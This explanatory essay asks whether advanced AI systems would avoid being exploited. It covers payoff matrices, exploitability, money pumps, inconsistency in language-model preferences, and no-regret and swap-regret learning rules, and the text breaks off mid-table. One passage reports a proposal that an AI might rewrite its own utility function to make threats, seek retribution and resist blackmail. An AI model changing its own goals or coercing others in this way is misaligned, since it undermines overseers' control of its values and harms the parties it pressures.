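# Whether Advanced AI Systems Would Avoid Being Exploited by Other Agents

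## What it means to be exploited in a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. It is usually applied to firms, bidders and states, but it applies just as well to software, which now makes many such choices. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that sellers on Airbnb, eBay and Amazon already use algorithms to set their terms, and agents built on language models can negotiate or trade for their users. An agent that deals with others repeatedly has habits. A pricing program may always match a rival's price cut within the hour, or a negotiating agent may always concede after the third refusal, and anyone who learns the habit can use it to plan their own moves.

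People disagree about whether more capable AI systems would avoid being exploited, partly because "exploited" has several meanings in the literature. Two people with opposite expectations may both be right, because they have different quantities in mind.

### Strategies, best responses and guarantees

The basic model is the payoff matrix. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same moment, and the cell where the two cross holds a payoff for each. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook, use rock-paper-scissors as an example. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The table shows only the row player's payoff, since the column player's is always the same number with the opposite sign:

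| Row player's choice | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player using a pure strategy always takes the same action, while a player using a mixed strategy chooses randomly among several actions with fixed probabilities. The payoff from a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs from each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose among the three actions at random with equal probability.

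The game is zero-sum because the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The analysis would be essentially the same if the payoffs added up to some other constant. Trade and negotiation are mostly general-sum, meaning the payoffs do not add up to a constant, and both sides can gain or both can lose.

A player's security value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself even if the other player sees its strategy and chooses the reply that hurts it most. In rock-paper-scissors the security value is 0, and a player secures it by playing each move with equal probability, since every reply to that mixture averages 0. This mixture is also the equilibrium strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium payoff equals its security value. So a player in such a game has a single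 target, the value of the game, and can secure it without knowing anything about the opponent.

### Exploitability

Once a game has a single value, it makes sense to score a strategy by how far it falls short. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes the score, for a two-player zero-sum game, in a form equivalent to this:

exploitability(s) = b(s) − v

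Here s is the player's strategy, b(s) is what an opponent earns on average by best-responding to s, and v is what that opponent would earn in equilibrium.

Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays rock beats the scissors and loses to the paper equally often, for an average of 0. Always playing scissors wins a quarter of the rounds and loses half, for an average of −0.25. Always playing paper wins half and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. No mixture of the three can do better than the best of them, so b(s) is 0.25, and since v is 0, the exploitability is 0.25 a round. Over a thousand rounds against an opponent who always plays paper, the player should expect to lose 250 points. Playing all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

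The opponent who plays paper every round is much easier to exploit than the player who favors rock. Anyone who notices can play scissors and win a full point each time. Exploiting another player's bias generally means adopting a bias of one's own, which others can exploit, and some researchers have looked for ways to limit that risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes algorithms by Ganzfried and Sandholm that track the "gifts" a player has received through an opponent's mistakes and never risk the value of the game in expectation.

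A strategy's exploitability doesn't depend on which opponent it actually faces, so good results against one opponent don't show that it is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who overuses rock can still break even against an opponent who always plays rock. For this reason *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns against judging agents by their results against a fixed set of opponents, which can favour brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used a general-purpose learning method to train an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature version of the card game. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a strategy close to equilibrium, but it would have lost about 2.4 a game, averaged over the two seats, to a best response. That is slightly more than a player who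 moves at random would lose to a best response.

Calculating exploitability exactly requires a search through the whole game, which is infeasible for no-limit Texas hold'em with its roughly 10^160 decision points, so Timbers and colleagues train a second agent to find the best attack it can. The attacker's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability, so a failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. The measure is also too crude to distinguish a strong chess player who loses to one particular line of play from a player who always resigns, because a best-responding opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training the attacker needs, which is arguably closer to what most people want to know about an AI system.

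The formula loses its meaning outside zero-sum games, because there is no single value v to subtract. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses a similar measure that averages, over all the players, what each could gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the average of the two players' exploitabilities. In a general-sum game, it measures distance from equilibrium, but a player can do very badly even at an exact equilibrium.

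### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

In the game of Chicken two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The driver who keeps going while the other swerves wins, and if neither swerves they crash. Each cell now needs two numbers, the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

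The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, each with one driver going straight and the other swerving, and a symmetric one in mixed strategies. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, swerving earns 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p, and going straight earns 4(1 − p). A driver will randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at p = 1/2. In this mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight half the time, they crash in a quarter of the rounds, and each averages a payoff of 2.

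The security value in Chicken is 1. A driver who always swerves gets at least 1 whatever the other driver does, and any chance of going straight lowers that guarantee, because the other driver may go straight too.

The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. Each player can cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The security value is again 1, but here a player guarantees it by defecting.

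Suppose that instead of both players choosing at the same time, one commits publicly to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and the other then best-responds. The most the committing player can earn this way is its Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) observe in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that this value is never lower than the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and is often higher. In Chicken it is 4, because a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel makes swerving the other driver's best response. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it is only 1, because the other player defects whatever the first commits to.

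### The driver who always yields

Suppose one driver swerves in every round of a long series while the other always goes straight. The driver who swerves earns 1 a round, half of what it would average in the symmetric equilibrium, and the other earns 4. Most people would say the driver who goes straight is taking advantage of the one who swerves.

It is hard to say what the yielding driver is doing wrong. It receives its full security value. Swerving is the best response to an opponent who goes straight, so the two drivers are at a Nash equilibrium. The yielding driver also passes a standard test for learning algorithms, because its external regret is zero. External regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best single action, with the opponent's moves held fixed. The only other action here is to go straight, which would have caused a crash every round and earned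 nothing in total.

External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it ignores how the opponent might have responded to different play. If the driver had gone straight for twenty rounds, the opponent might have started to swerve. Hartline describes the underlying setting as "stateless", meaning that an action affects only the payoff of its own round. This is a fair description of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, but a poor one of two agents who watch and adjust to each other. The later theory of learning in games, including stricter measures such as swap regret, has had to address this limitation.

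### Five senses of being exploited

At least five distinct complaints go by the same name.

One form of exploitation is a sure loss that an agent brings on itself through inconsistent choices. An agent that will pay a little to swap A for B, a little more to swap B for C, and more again to swap C for A ends up with A again and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump. The other party needs no strategic skill and just has to keep offering trades.

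Another way to be exploited is to get less than one's security value, the payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other players do. For example, a player in a prisoner's dilemma who keeps cooperating with a constant defector gets 0 each round, when defecting would guarantee at least 1.

In work on poker, chess and Go, being exploited usually means losing to a best-responding opponent in a zero-sum game, and the exploitability formula gives the size of the loss.

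Researchers who study learning algorithms tend to judge exploitation by how much the other player earns. They call a player that adjusts its play by a fixed rule from past results a learner, and a player that knows or guesses the rule and plans around it an optimizer. The learner is exploited, in their sense, if it lets the optimizer earn more than the optimizer's Stackelberg value. Hartline calls a learning rule manipulable if, in some game, this surplus does not fade as the rounds go by. The Stackelberg value is the baseline because an optimizer can earn that much just by playing its Stackelberg strategy every round, since any sensible learner eventually finds the best response. Anything the optimizer earns beyond that comes from manipulating the learning process.

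People also say an agent is exploited when it accepts an unfair share, which is what seems wrong with the driver who always yields. This meaning is the hardest of the five to define, because a payoff matrix contains no standard of fairness and doesn't even allow the players' payoffs to be compared. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by 1,000 doesn't change how that player should act, so "4 to 1" means little without a common unit. Payoffs could be compared in money, or by agreeing to treat the players alike when the game is symmetric. Even then, a fair share could be defined in several ways. In Chicken, the symmetric equilibrium gives each driver 2, taking turns gives each 2.5 on average, and swerving together gives each 3.

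For zero-sum games much of this variety is harmless. Security value, equilibrium payoff and Stackelberg value are all the same number there, so a player who drops below it has, by the same amount, lost to the opponent and let the opponent exceed its Stackelberg value. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) notes that Nash equilibrium and Stackelberg strategies are both natural extensions of cautious zero-sum play, and that they extend it to general-sum games in different ways. That is where the complaints come apart, as simple arithmetic on the games above shows (all figures are per round):

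| Play | Own payoff | Own security value | Opponent's payoff | Opponent's Stackelberg value | Own external regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock half the time, against constant paper | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Always cooperating, against constant defection | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always swerving, against always straight | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Always straight, against always straight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

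The rock-lover and the constant cooperator fail every test in the table. The yielding driver passes them all, and its opponent earns exactly the Stackelberg value. So a guarantee that optimizers earn no more than their Stackelberg value still allows the most lopsided equilibrium in Chicken. A crash is among the worst outcomes for both drivers and leaves each below its security value, but neither profits, so it seems wrong to say that either has exploited the other.

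The table leaves out the case where a learner earns at least its security value but the optimizer still earns more than its Stackelberg value. A learner without external regret earns at least its security value in the long run, because the best single action against any record of moves always does at least that well. Deng and colleagues prove that in some general-sum games an optimizer can still earn strictly more than its Stackelberg value, round after round, against a common type of no-external-regret learner that almost always plays the action with the best total record so far. They show that this cannot happen in constant-sum games.

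The tests can also conflict. To get more than 1, the yielding driver has to go straight at least some of the time, and against an opponent who never swerves, it gets 0 in every such round. Demanding a fair share can therefore leave the driver with less than its security value. Whether the demand is worth making depends on whether the opponent will change course, which can't be determined from the payoff matrix alone.

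## The view that competition removes exploitable behaviour

The best-known argument that advanced AI would avoid exploitation concerns sure losses, which an agent incurs through inconsistent choices. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) made this argument as part of a larger claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a tendency to choose as an economist's rational agent would. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses resources to anyone who notices the inconsistency, and these losses create pressure to correct it. A system that develops under enough of this pressure should end up with consistent preferences.

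### The money pump

Harris's summary of later work on the question describes an agent that will pay $1 to swap an apple for an orange and another $1 to swap back. After the two trades, it has the apple it started with and $2 less. If nothing changes, the trader can offer the same two swaps again, and an agent that began with $100 has no money left after fifty rounds. The trader needs only an orange to start with and runs no risk.

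Longer cycles work the same way. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will keep driving in circles, wasting time and energy, even if nobody is trying to profit. Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". Because the system's own values are the standard, an agent that gives its money away on purpose is not exploited.

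Economists have shown exactly how money pumps relate to inconsistency in purchase records. Suppose a customer buys two cups of coffee when the price is $5 and only one when it is $3. If the customer's tastes haven't changed, a second cup was worth at least $5 to them on the first day and at most $3 on the second, so a trader could sell them the cup at $5, buy it back at $3 and keep $2. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) gives the general result, which was already known. A record of purchases contains no money pump if and only if there is a well-behaved utility function U such that every purchase maximises U(x) − p·x, the value of the goods x minus their cost at prices p.

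### Where the pressure comes from

Omohundro argues that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, so markets push agents towards rational behaviour, and natural selection does something similar to species. He concedes that both forces act only on faults that competitors are currently exploiting. But he argues that a self-improving AI would look for every possible vulnerability in its own structure, and would remove them all if this didn't take too many resources. Without this claim about self-improvement, the argument supports only the removal of faults that somebody is already exploiting.

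In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales gives a version of the argument that doesn't need self-modification, which he thinks may not happen, though he rejects the argument's conclusion. In this version, developers will work hard to make systems competent, and they and their customers will keep the most capable systems and drop the others. AI will also help to improve AI, perhaps by generating training data or finding better training algorithms. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all three processes should make systems less exploitable.

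This seems right for money pumps that occur. If an agent loses two dollars on every pair of swaps, the loss shows up in the accounts, and whoever runs the agent has an obvious reason to fix it. The fix may also be simple. If the agent with the apple adopts a rule never to pay for something it has already given up, it buys the orange but refuses the second trade. Its contradictory preferences haven't changed, but the trader can no longer exploit them.

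Philosophers have had a similar argument about incomplete preferences, where an agent can't rank some pairs of options. Such an agent might swap an apple for an orange, and then the orange for a slightly bruised apple, because it can't rank the orange against either apple. It ends up with a worse apple than it started with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Gustafsson's money-pump argument against incomplete preferences and a reply by Petersen, who proposed a rule for making a series of choices that protects such agents from money pumps. Thornley also denies that the argument works for advanced AI, while Bales suspects that it succeeds when the aim is to predict how an AI will behave. If Petersen is right, an AI could avoid sure losses and still have incomplete preferences.

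### Bales's reply

Bales expects competitive pressure to reduce exploitability without eliminating it. His first example is company boards, which face ruthless competition and often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one, so its preferences form a cycle even though each director's are consistent. Democracies can produce cycles too, as one governing party replaces another. Bales reasons that either the cycles do little harm in practice or these ways of deciding have benefits that outweigh the harm. He calls such arguments "handwavey", and the boards are weaker evidence than they first appear, since a board can decline to reopen a settled question. They do show that an organisation can survive competition with inconsistent preferences.

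He also doubts that intelligence and consistency go together. Researchers have observed that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of rational choice, possibly because more intelligent agents make finer distinctions and have preferences about more things, which gives them more opportunities to be inconsistent.

His main argument is a cost-benefit one, that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. A money pump requires somebody who knows about the agent's inconsistent preferences, wants to profit from them and has the means to do so. For example, a trader who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit a cycle in an AI's preferences about it. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's prediction, likewise objects that an agent can be exploitable in theory without losing much in practice.

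Immunity to money pumps also doesn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or others with better information. An agent with consistent preferences may believe that a share is worth $50, buy it at that price from a seller who knows it is worth $30, and so lose $20. Bales points out that the effort spent on making preferences consistent could instead go into teaching the system about financial markets, which would probably be more useful for an AI that trades shares.

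Full consistency may be impossible in any case. To calculate expected utility, an agent has to consider every state the world might be in, and thirty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion combinations. Some researchers conclude that no real agent could even behave as if it had done the calculation. Bales accepts that the computation is a real problem, but he calls it an "overreaction" to reject the whole view because of it, since an agent can use a coarser description of the world or a method that gives approximately the right answers.

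Another drawback arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor must drop one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, even though the original AI considers A worse than C. So an inconsistent AI may not want to pass on a corrected version of its preferences, which is a problem for Omohundro's picture of a system that removes its own faults.

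Training has a related limit, since it corrects only what the reward penalises. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers a system whose reward function punishes it for taking too great a risk of killing, whatever else is at stake. Such a system violates the axioms of expected utility, but its training does not push it towards maximising expected value, because it loses no reward by refusing to kill, even when refusing leads to enormous harm.

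Bales is left with a weaker prediction, that advanced AI will move closer to being immune to sure losses, especially in situations it is likely to encounter and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. Citing the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bales mentions one version in which an AI avoids the kinds of exploitation that humans can carry out. This is probably the best answer for defenders of the original view. They would give up the claim of perfect consistency but keep most of the practical conclusion, at least about human traders.

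Bales gives another reason not to use the argument to predict what an AI will do, which is that an agent can avoid every money pump without maximising expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). An agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of these, completeness and transitivity, make up what *Utility Engineering* (2025) calls coherent preferences. A third, independence, also has a money-pump argument behind it, but nobody has found one for the fourth, continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to remove a 0.01% risk or an even smaller one. This may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss.

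### Inconsistency in current language models

If competition removes exploitable behaviour, it should be making AI systems more consistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items, varying the wording and the order. In a task about whom a runaway car should hit, one model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

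Occasional inconsistencies could be random error, so the researchers tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the pattern. If it could, an agent that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than noise can explain. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted their choices better, which makes these models look rather like Bales's company board. The number of rankings needed varied a good deal. For Gemma 4 31B, one was enough to fit the moral dilemmas, but the jokes task needed about three.

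Inconsistency of this kind can also affect prices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much the person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model values flight A at $300 and flight B at $250, but also judges that the two would be equally attractive if A cost $80 more than B. An agent that trades on these answers could buy B for $250, pay $80 to swap it for A, and sell A for $300, losing $30. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements between the two kinds of answer, and averaging over repeated questions doesn't remove them.

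Neither group tried to trade with the models, so it isn't known how much money a trader could extract. The evidence is mixed on whether further development removes the inconsistency. In *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom*, a 2025 test of ten Llama models, only the chat and instruct versions, which had received additional training, made intransitive choices. There were few violations and the models are now old, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if every stage of training made a system more consistent.

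Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from random variation between attempts. In one family of models, this share fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. This is only indirect evidence about money pumps, because random error is different from a preference cycle and the larger models made fewer errors overall. However, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that an intervention that deliberately shifted models' preferences in portfolio choices could also make them less sensitive to economically irrelevant features. Designers can apparently correct at least some of these faults once they look for them.

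### From sure losses to strategic losses

Most of the other complaints about exploitation don't involve inconsistent preferences. The player who chooses rock half the time consistently prefers winning to tying and tying to losing, but still loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. Yielding to a credible threat is also consistent, since the driver who always swerves prefers a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0.

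The argument from pressure might still apply, because designers have a reason to change an agent after any visible loss, whatever its cause. Harris's summary of Bales lists interactions with other agents among the settings where AI might approximately avoid exploitation. This is plausible for the player who favours rock if some opponents play paper. But if every opponent in training plays the three moves with equal probability, the player averages 0 whatever it does, so nothing pushes it away from rock. Even game-playing programs stronger than any human have kept weaknesses that their training didn't expose.

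Someone also has to notice the loss. An owner whose shopping agent pays $90 for something may never learn that a better negotiator would have paid $80. A money pump is unusually easy to detect because it leaves the agent with exactly what it had before, but less money.

Competition can reinforce the yielding driver's habit of swerving. Against an opponent who never swerves, going straight earns 0 instead of 1, so training on results will strengthen the habit. Competition among many agents doesn't remove it either. Suppose drivers meet at random, some always go straight, the rest always swerve, and owners copy whichever type earns more. As in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, both types earn the same on average when half the drivers go straight. Going straight earns more than swerving when fewer than half do it, and less when more than half do, so the population settles at an even split. The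 drivers that always swerve still get the worse outcome whenever they meet one that goes straight, but because their average earnings match those of the other type, their owners have no reason to switch.

An agent might escape this position by changing what it wants. Omohundro mentions that an agent could add a desire for retribution to its utility function and reveal the change to others to deter them from harming it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extend the idea, suggesting that an advanced AI might modify its utility function to get better at bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. This is a much stronger claim than the claim that competition removes inconsistency. The same pressure that helps one agent resist threats would also help another make them.

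Bales leaves open whether exploitation between AIs will resemble exploitation between humans. An adversary with access to an AI's source code could find faults that no human trader would discover from its behaviour, which would make immunity to exploitation more valuable. The same access would also make a disposition to yield easier to find, however consistent the AI was.

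## The view that learning rules can guarantee protection

Researchers who study learning algorithms design a rule for choosing actions, then prove a limit on how badly an agent that follows it can do against any opponent, whatever its goals. They don't rely on competitors to find the agent's weaknesses. Their theorems cover three of the five kinds of exploitation: getting less than one's security value, losing to a best-responding opponent in a zero-sum game, and letting an optimizer earn more than its Stackelberg value.

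The simplest such rule is minimax play, which means always using the mixed strategy that guarantees the player's security value. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each move at random with equal probability. The player has to know the payoff matrix and solve it in advance. The player also averages only 0 against an opponent who always plays paper, when playing scissors would win every round.

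A learner can avoid both drawbacks by starting with no knowledge and adjusting to results. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) recall a classic result that two players who run no-regret learning rules in a repeated zero-sum game each get at least their minimax value. According to the paper, this fact underlies many of the superhuman results in poker and Go.

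### External regret

Hartline sets out the standard model. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one of k actions, receives a payoff between 0 and h, and then sees what every other action would have earned. Write aᵢ for the action it picks in round i and uᵢ(a) for what action a would earn in that round. Its external regret per round is

regret = (1/n) × [max over a of Σ uᵢ(a) − Σ uᵢ(aᵢ)]

A learner's regret over n rounds is the total payoff the best single action would have earned, minus what the learner actually earned. Under a no-regret rule, expected regret per round shrinks to zero as n grows, for every sequence of payoffs, including those chosen by an adversary who knows the rule. The learner doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs, or even that it has an opponent.

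An obvious rule, known as follow the leader, is to play the action with the highest total payoff so far. It is the best possible rule when the payoffs come from the same distribution every round, but an adversary can make it fail. Suppose there are two actions, and in every round the adversary gives 0 to the one the learner is about to play and 1 to the other. After n rounds, the learner has earned nothing. The lead has alternated between the two actions, so playing either one throughout would have earned about n/2.

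An adversary can exploit any deterministic learning rule by working out the learner's next action from the record of play, then giving that action a payoff of 0 and all the others 1. Over n rounds the learner earns nothing, but it must have used some action at most half the time, and that action would have earned at least n/2 if played every round. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives an example from matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and the optimizer wins 1 if the coins differ. An optimizer that runs a copy of a deterministic learner wins 1 every round, twice its Stackelberg value of 1/2.

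So the learner has to randomise. The opponent can know the rule and even the exact probabilities for the next round, as long as it can't foresee the draw.

### Exponential weights

The best-known no-regret rule is called exponential weights, multiplicative weights or Hedge. It works as follows:

1. Keep a running total U(a) of what each action would have earned so far.
2. Give each action the weight (1 + ε)^(U(a)/h), where ε is a small positive number called the learning rate.
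3. Choose each action with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
4. After the round, update the totals and repeat.

For example, suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays paper, and count a loss as 0, a tie as 1/2 and a win as 1. With ε set to 1, a win doubles an action's weight and a tie multiplies it by about 1.4. The learner's probabilities change like this:

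| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| 2 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 4 | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

A learning rate this high works well against a constant opponent, but it makes the rule behave much like follow the leader, which an adversary can predict. A low rate makes the learner harder to mislead and slower to find a good action. The theorem behind the rule shows both effects. If OPT is the total for the best single action, the learner's expected total is at least

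(1 − ε) × OPT − (h/ε) × ln k

The learner loses at most εhn from the first term, because OPT can't exceed hn. It loses at most (h/ε) ln k from the second. Raising ε increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two bounds are equal when ε = √(ln k / n), and dividing their sum by n gives a regret of at most 2h√(ln k / n) per round.

With payoffs from 0 to 1, three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.021. If rock-paper-scissors is scored from −1 to 1, the range of payoffs is twice as wide, so the bound is about 0.042. A player using exponential weights can then expect to average no worse than −0.042 a round, even against an opponent who knows exactly how it learns. Playing four times as many rounds halves this bound. The player who chooses rock half the time loses 0.25 a round to a best response, however long the game lasts.

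Many agents get less information than this model assumes. A seller who charges $20 doesn't find out what $25 would have brought in. Hartline describes a learner that deals with this by trying a random action in a small share of rounds and dividing each payoff by the probability of choosing that action. If an action had a 10% chance of being chosen and earned 0.5, the learner records 5. It records 0 for that action whenever it picks another, so the estimates are right on average. The best bound Hartline quotes for this case is 2.63h√(k ln k / n), or about 0.048 in the same example, so the missing information roughly doubles the bound.

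In general-sum games, a no-regret rule guarantees the learner its security value in the long run. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) proves that no learning rule can guarantee more, because the opponent might want only to harm the learner.

### What an optimizer can earn

The theorems so far limit the learner's loss. Deng and colleagues asked how much the optimizer can gain. Their first result is that, against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value.

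The optimizer only has to play its Stackelberg strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the action the optimizer wants. Suppose a tax authority decides how often to audit, and a taxpayer saves $100 by cheating in a year without an audit but loses $300 in a year with one. If the authority audits 25% of the time, the taxpayer breaks even on average and may cheat or not. At 26%, cheating costs the taxpayer an average of $4 each time. A taxpayer who kept cheating in some fixed share of years would build up regret in proportion to the number of years, so a no-regret taxpayer must cheat more and more rarely. The authority gets almost everything it could have had from committing publicly to 25%, but has to carry out a few extra audits. The general proof adjusts the optimizer's strategy in the same way. It assumes that no mixture of the learner's other actions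 always does at least as well as the action the optimizer wants, since otherwise there might be no adjustment that breaks the tie.

Deng and colleagues then look for conditions under which the optimizer can't get more than its Stackelberg value. One such condition is that the game is constant-sum. The frequencies with which the optimizer used its actions over the whole series can be treated as a mixed strategy. A no-regret learner earned at least about as much as the best single reply to that mixed strategy would have. Because the payoffs add up to a constant, the optimizer got at most about what the mixed strategy earns against its best reply. The latter can't exceed the optimizer's security value, which equals its Stackelberg value in these games.

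This proof fails when the payoffs don't add up to a constant, because the learner's earnings then do little to constrain the optimizer's. In these general-sum games, when the learner has three or more actions, an optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value against exponential weights and similar rules.

### Swap regret

External regret is a weak test because it compares the learner's play only with playing one action every time. In a long match of rock-paper-scissors, both players might happen to show the same move every round, with each move coming up a third of the time. Every round is then a tie, so the learner averages 0. Playing any single move throughout would also have averaged 0 against this opponent, so the learner has no external regret. But if it had played paper wherever it played rock, scissors wherever it played paper, and rock wherever it played scissors, it would have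 won every round.

Swap regret picks this up. Let f be any rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one. The swap regret per round is

swap regret = (1/n) × max over f of Σ [uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − uᵢ(aᵢ)]

In the match where every round is a tie, swap regret is 1, the largest it could be. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because the possible replacements include using the same action in every round.

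If the learner has no swap regret, the optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner plays b, the optimizer's moves average out to some mixed strategy, and b must be nearly a best response to it, since otherwise the learner would have gained by replacing b. So in those rounds the optimizer earns about what it would have earned by committing to that mixed strategy and receiving b in reply, which by definition is at most the Stackelberg value. The optimizer's average over all rounds can't be higher than its average in the best group. A guarantee of no external regret would not be enough for this argument, because the learner could play b when b is a bad reply and make up for it in other rounds.

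For a learner with only two actions, as in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the weaker condition is enough. The learner could replace all its choices with the first action, replace them all with the second, or swap the two actions. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so if neither of those is positive in the long run, the gain from swapping isn't either. In the prisoner's dilemma, any no-regret learner comes to defect in almost every round. This limits its opponent to an average payoff of at most 1 in the long run, but it also rules out lasting cooperation.

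Rules without swap regret are fairly easy to build. Blum and Mansour showed how to make one from k copies of an ordinary no-regret rule, one for each action, where each copy handles the rounds in which the learner plays its action. In every round, each copy gives a probability for each action. The learner then finds a set of probabilities that gives the same result whether it uses them to pick an action directly or to pick a copy and then draw an action from that copy's probabilities. Suppose there are two actions, the first copy gives action 2 probability 0.2, and the second gives action 1 probability 0.3. The learner plays action 1 with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

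After the round, each copy receives the payoffs scaled by the probability of its own action. Each copy has little regret over its share of play, so replacing any action with another everywhere it was played would have gained little. When the ordinary rule is exponential weights, Hartline bounds the swap regret of a refined version at 2h√(k ln k / n), or about 0.036 for three actions and 10,000 rounds when h = 1. In this example, that is less than twice the bound on ordinary regret.

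In another method, the learner forecasts the probability of each move the optimizer could make next and plays a best response to that forecast. The forecasts have to be calibrated, so that in the rounds where the learner predicted a 30% chance of paper, paper came up about 30% of the time. Since the learner's beliefs are then right on average whenever it acts on them, it would gain little by replacing any of its actions with another.

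In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call a learning rule non-manipulable if the opponent can always do as well in the long run by repeating one fixed mixed strategy as by varying its play. For a single learner, the no-regret rules with this property are exactly the rules without swap regret, so no weaker property would give a no-regret rule this protection. Collina and colleagues value non-manipulability partly for its simplicity, because a learner that doesn't know what its opponent wants can at least expect the opponent to gain nothing from complicated schemes.

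### The menu of outcomes

A guarantee about the optimizer's earnings doesn't show that the learner is better off. To study the learner's side, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe each learning rule by its "menu", the set of long-run outcomes that an optimizer can bring about against it. An outcome is a table of how often each pair of actions occurs, which is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs. The learner chooses a rule without knowing the optimizer's payoffs, and the optimizer then picks its favourite outcome from the menu.

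In Chicken, three rules give the following results against an opponent with the usual payoffs:

| Learner's rule | Outcomes on the menu | Opponent's favourite | Learner's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
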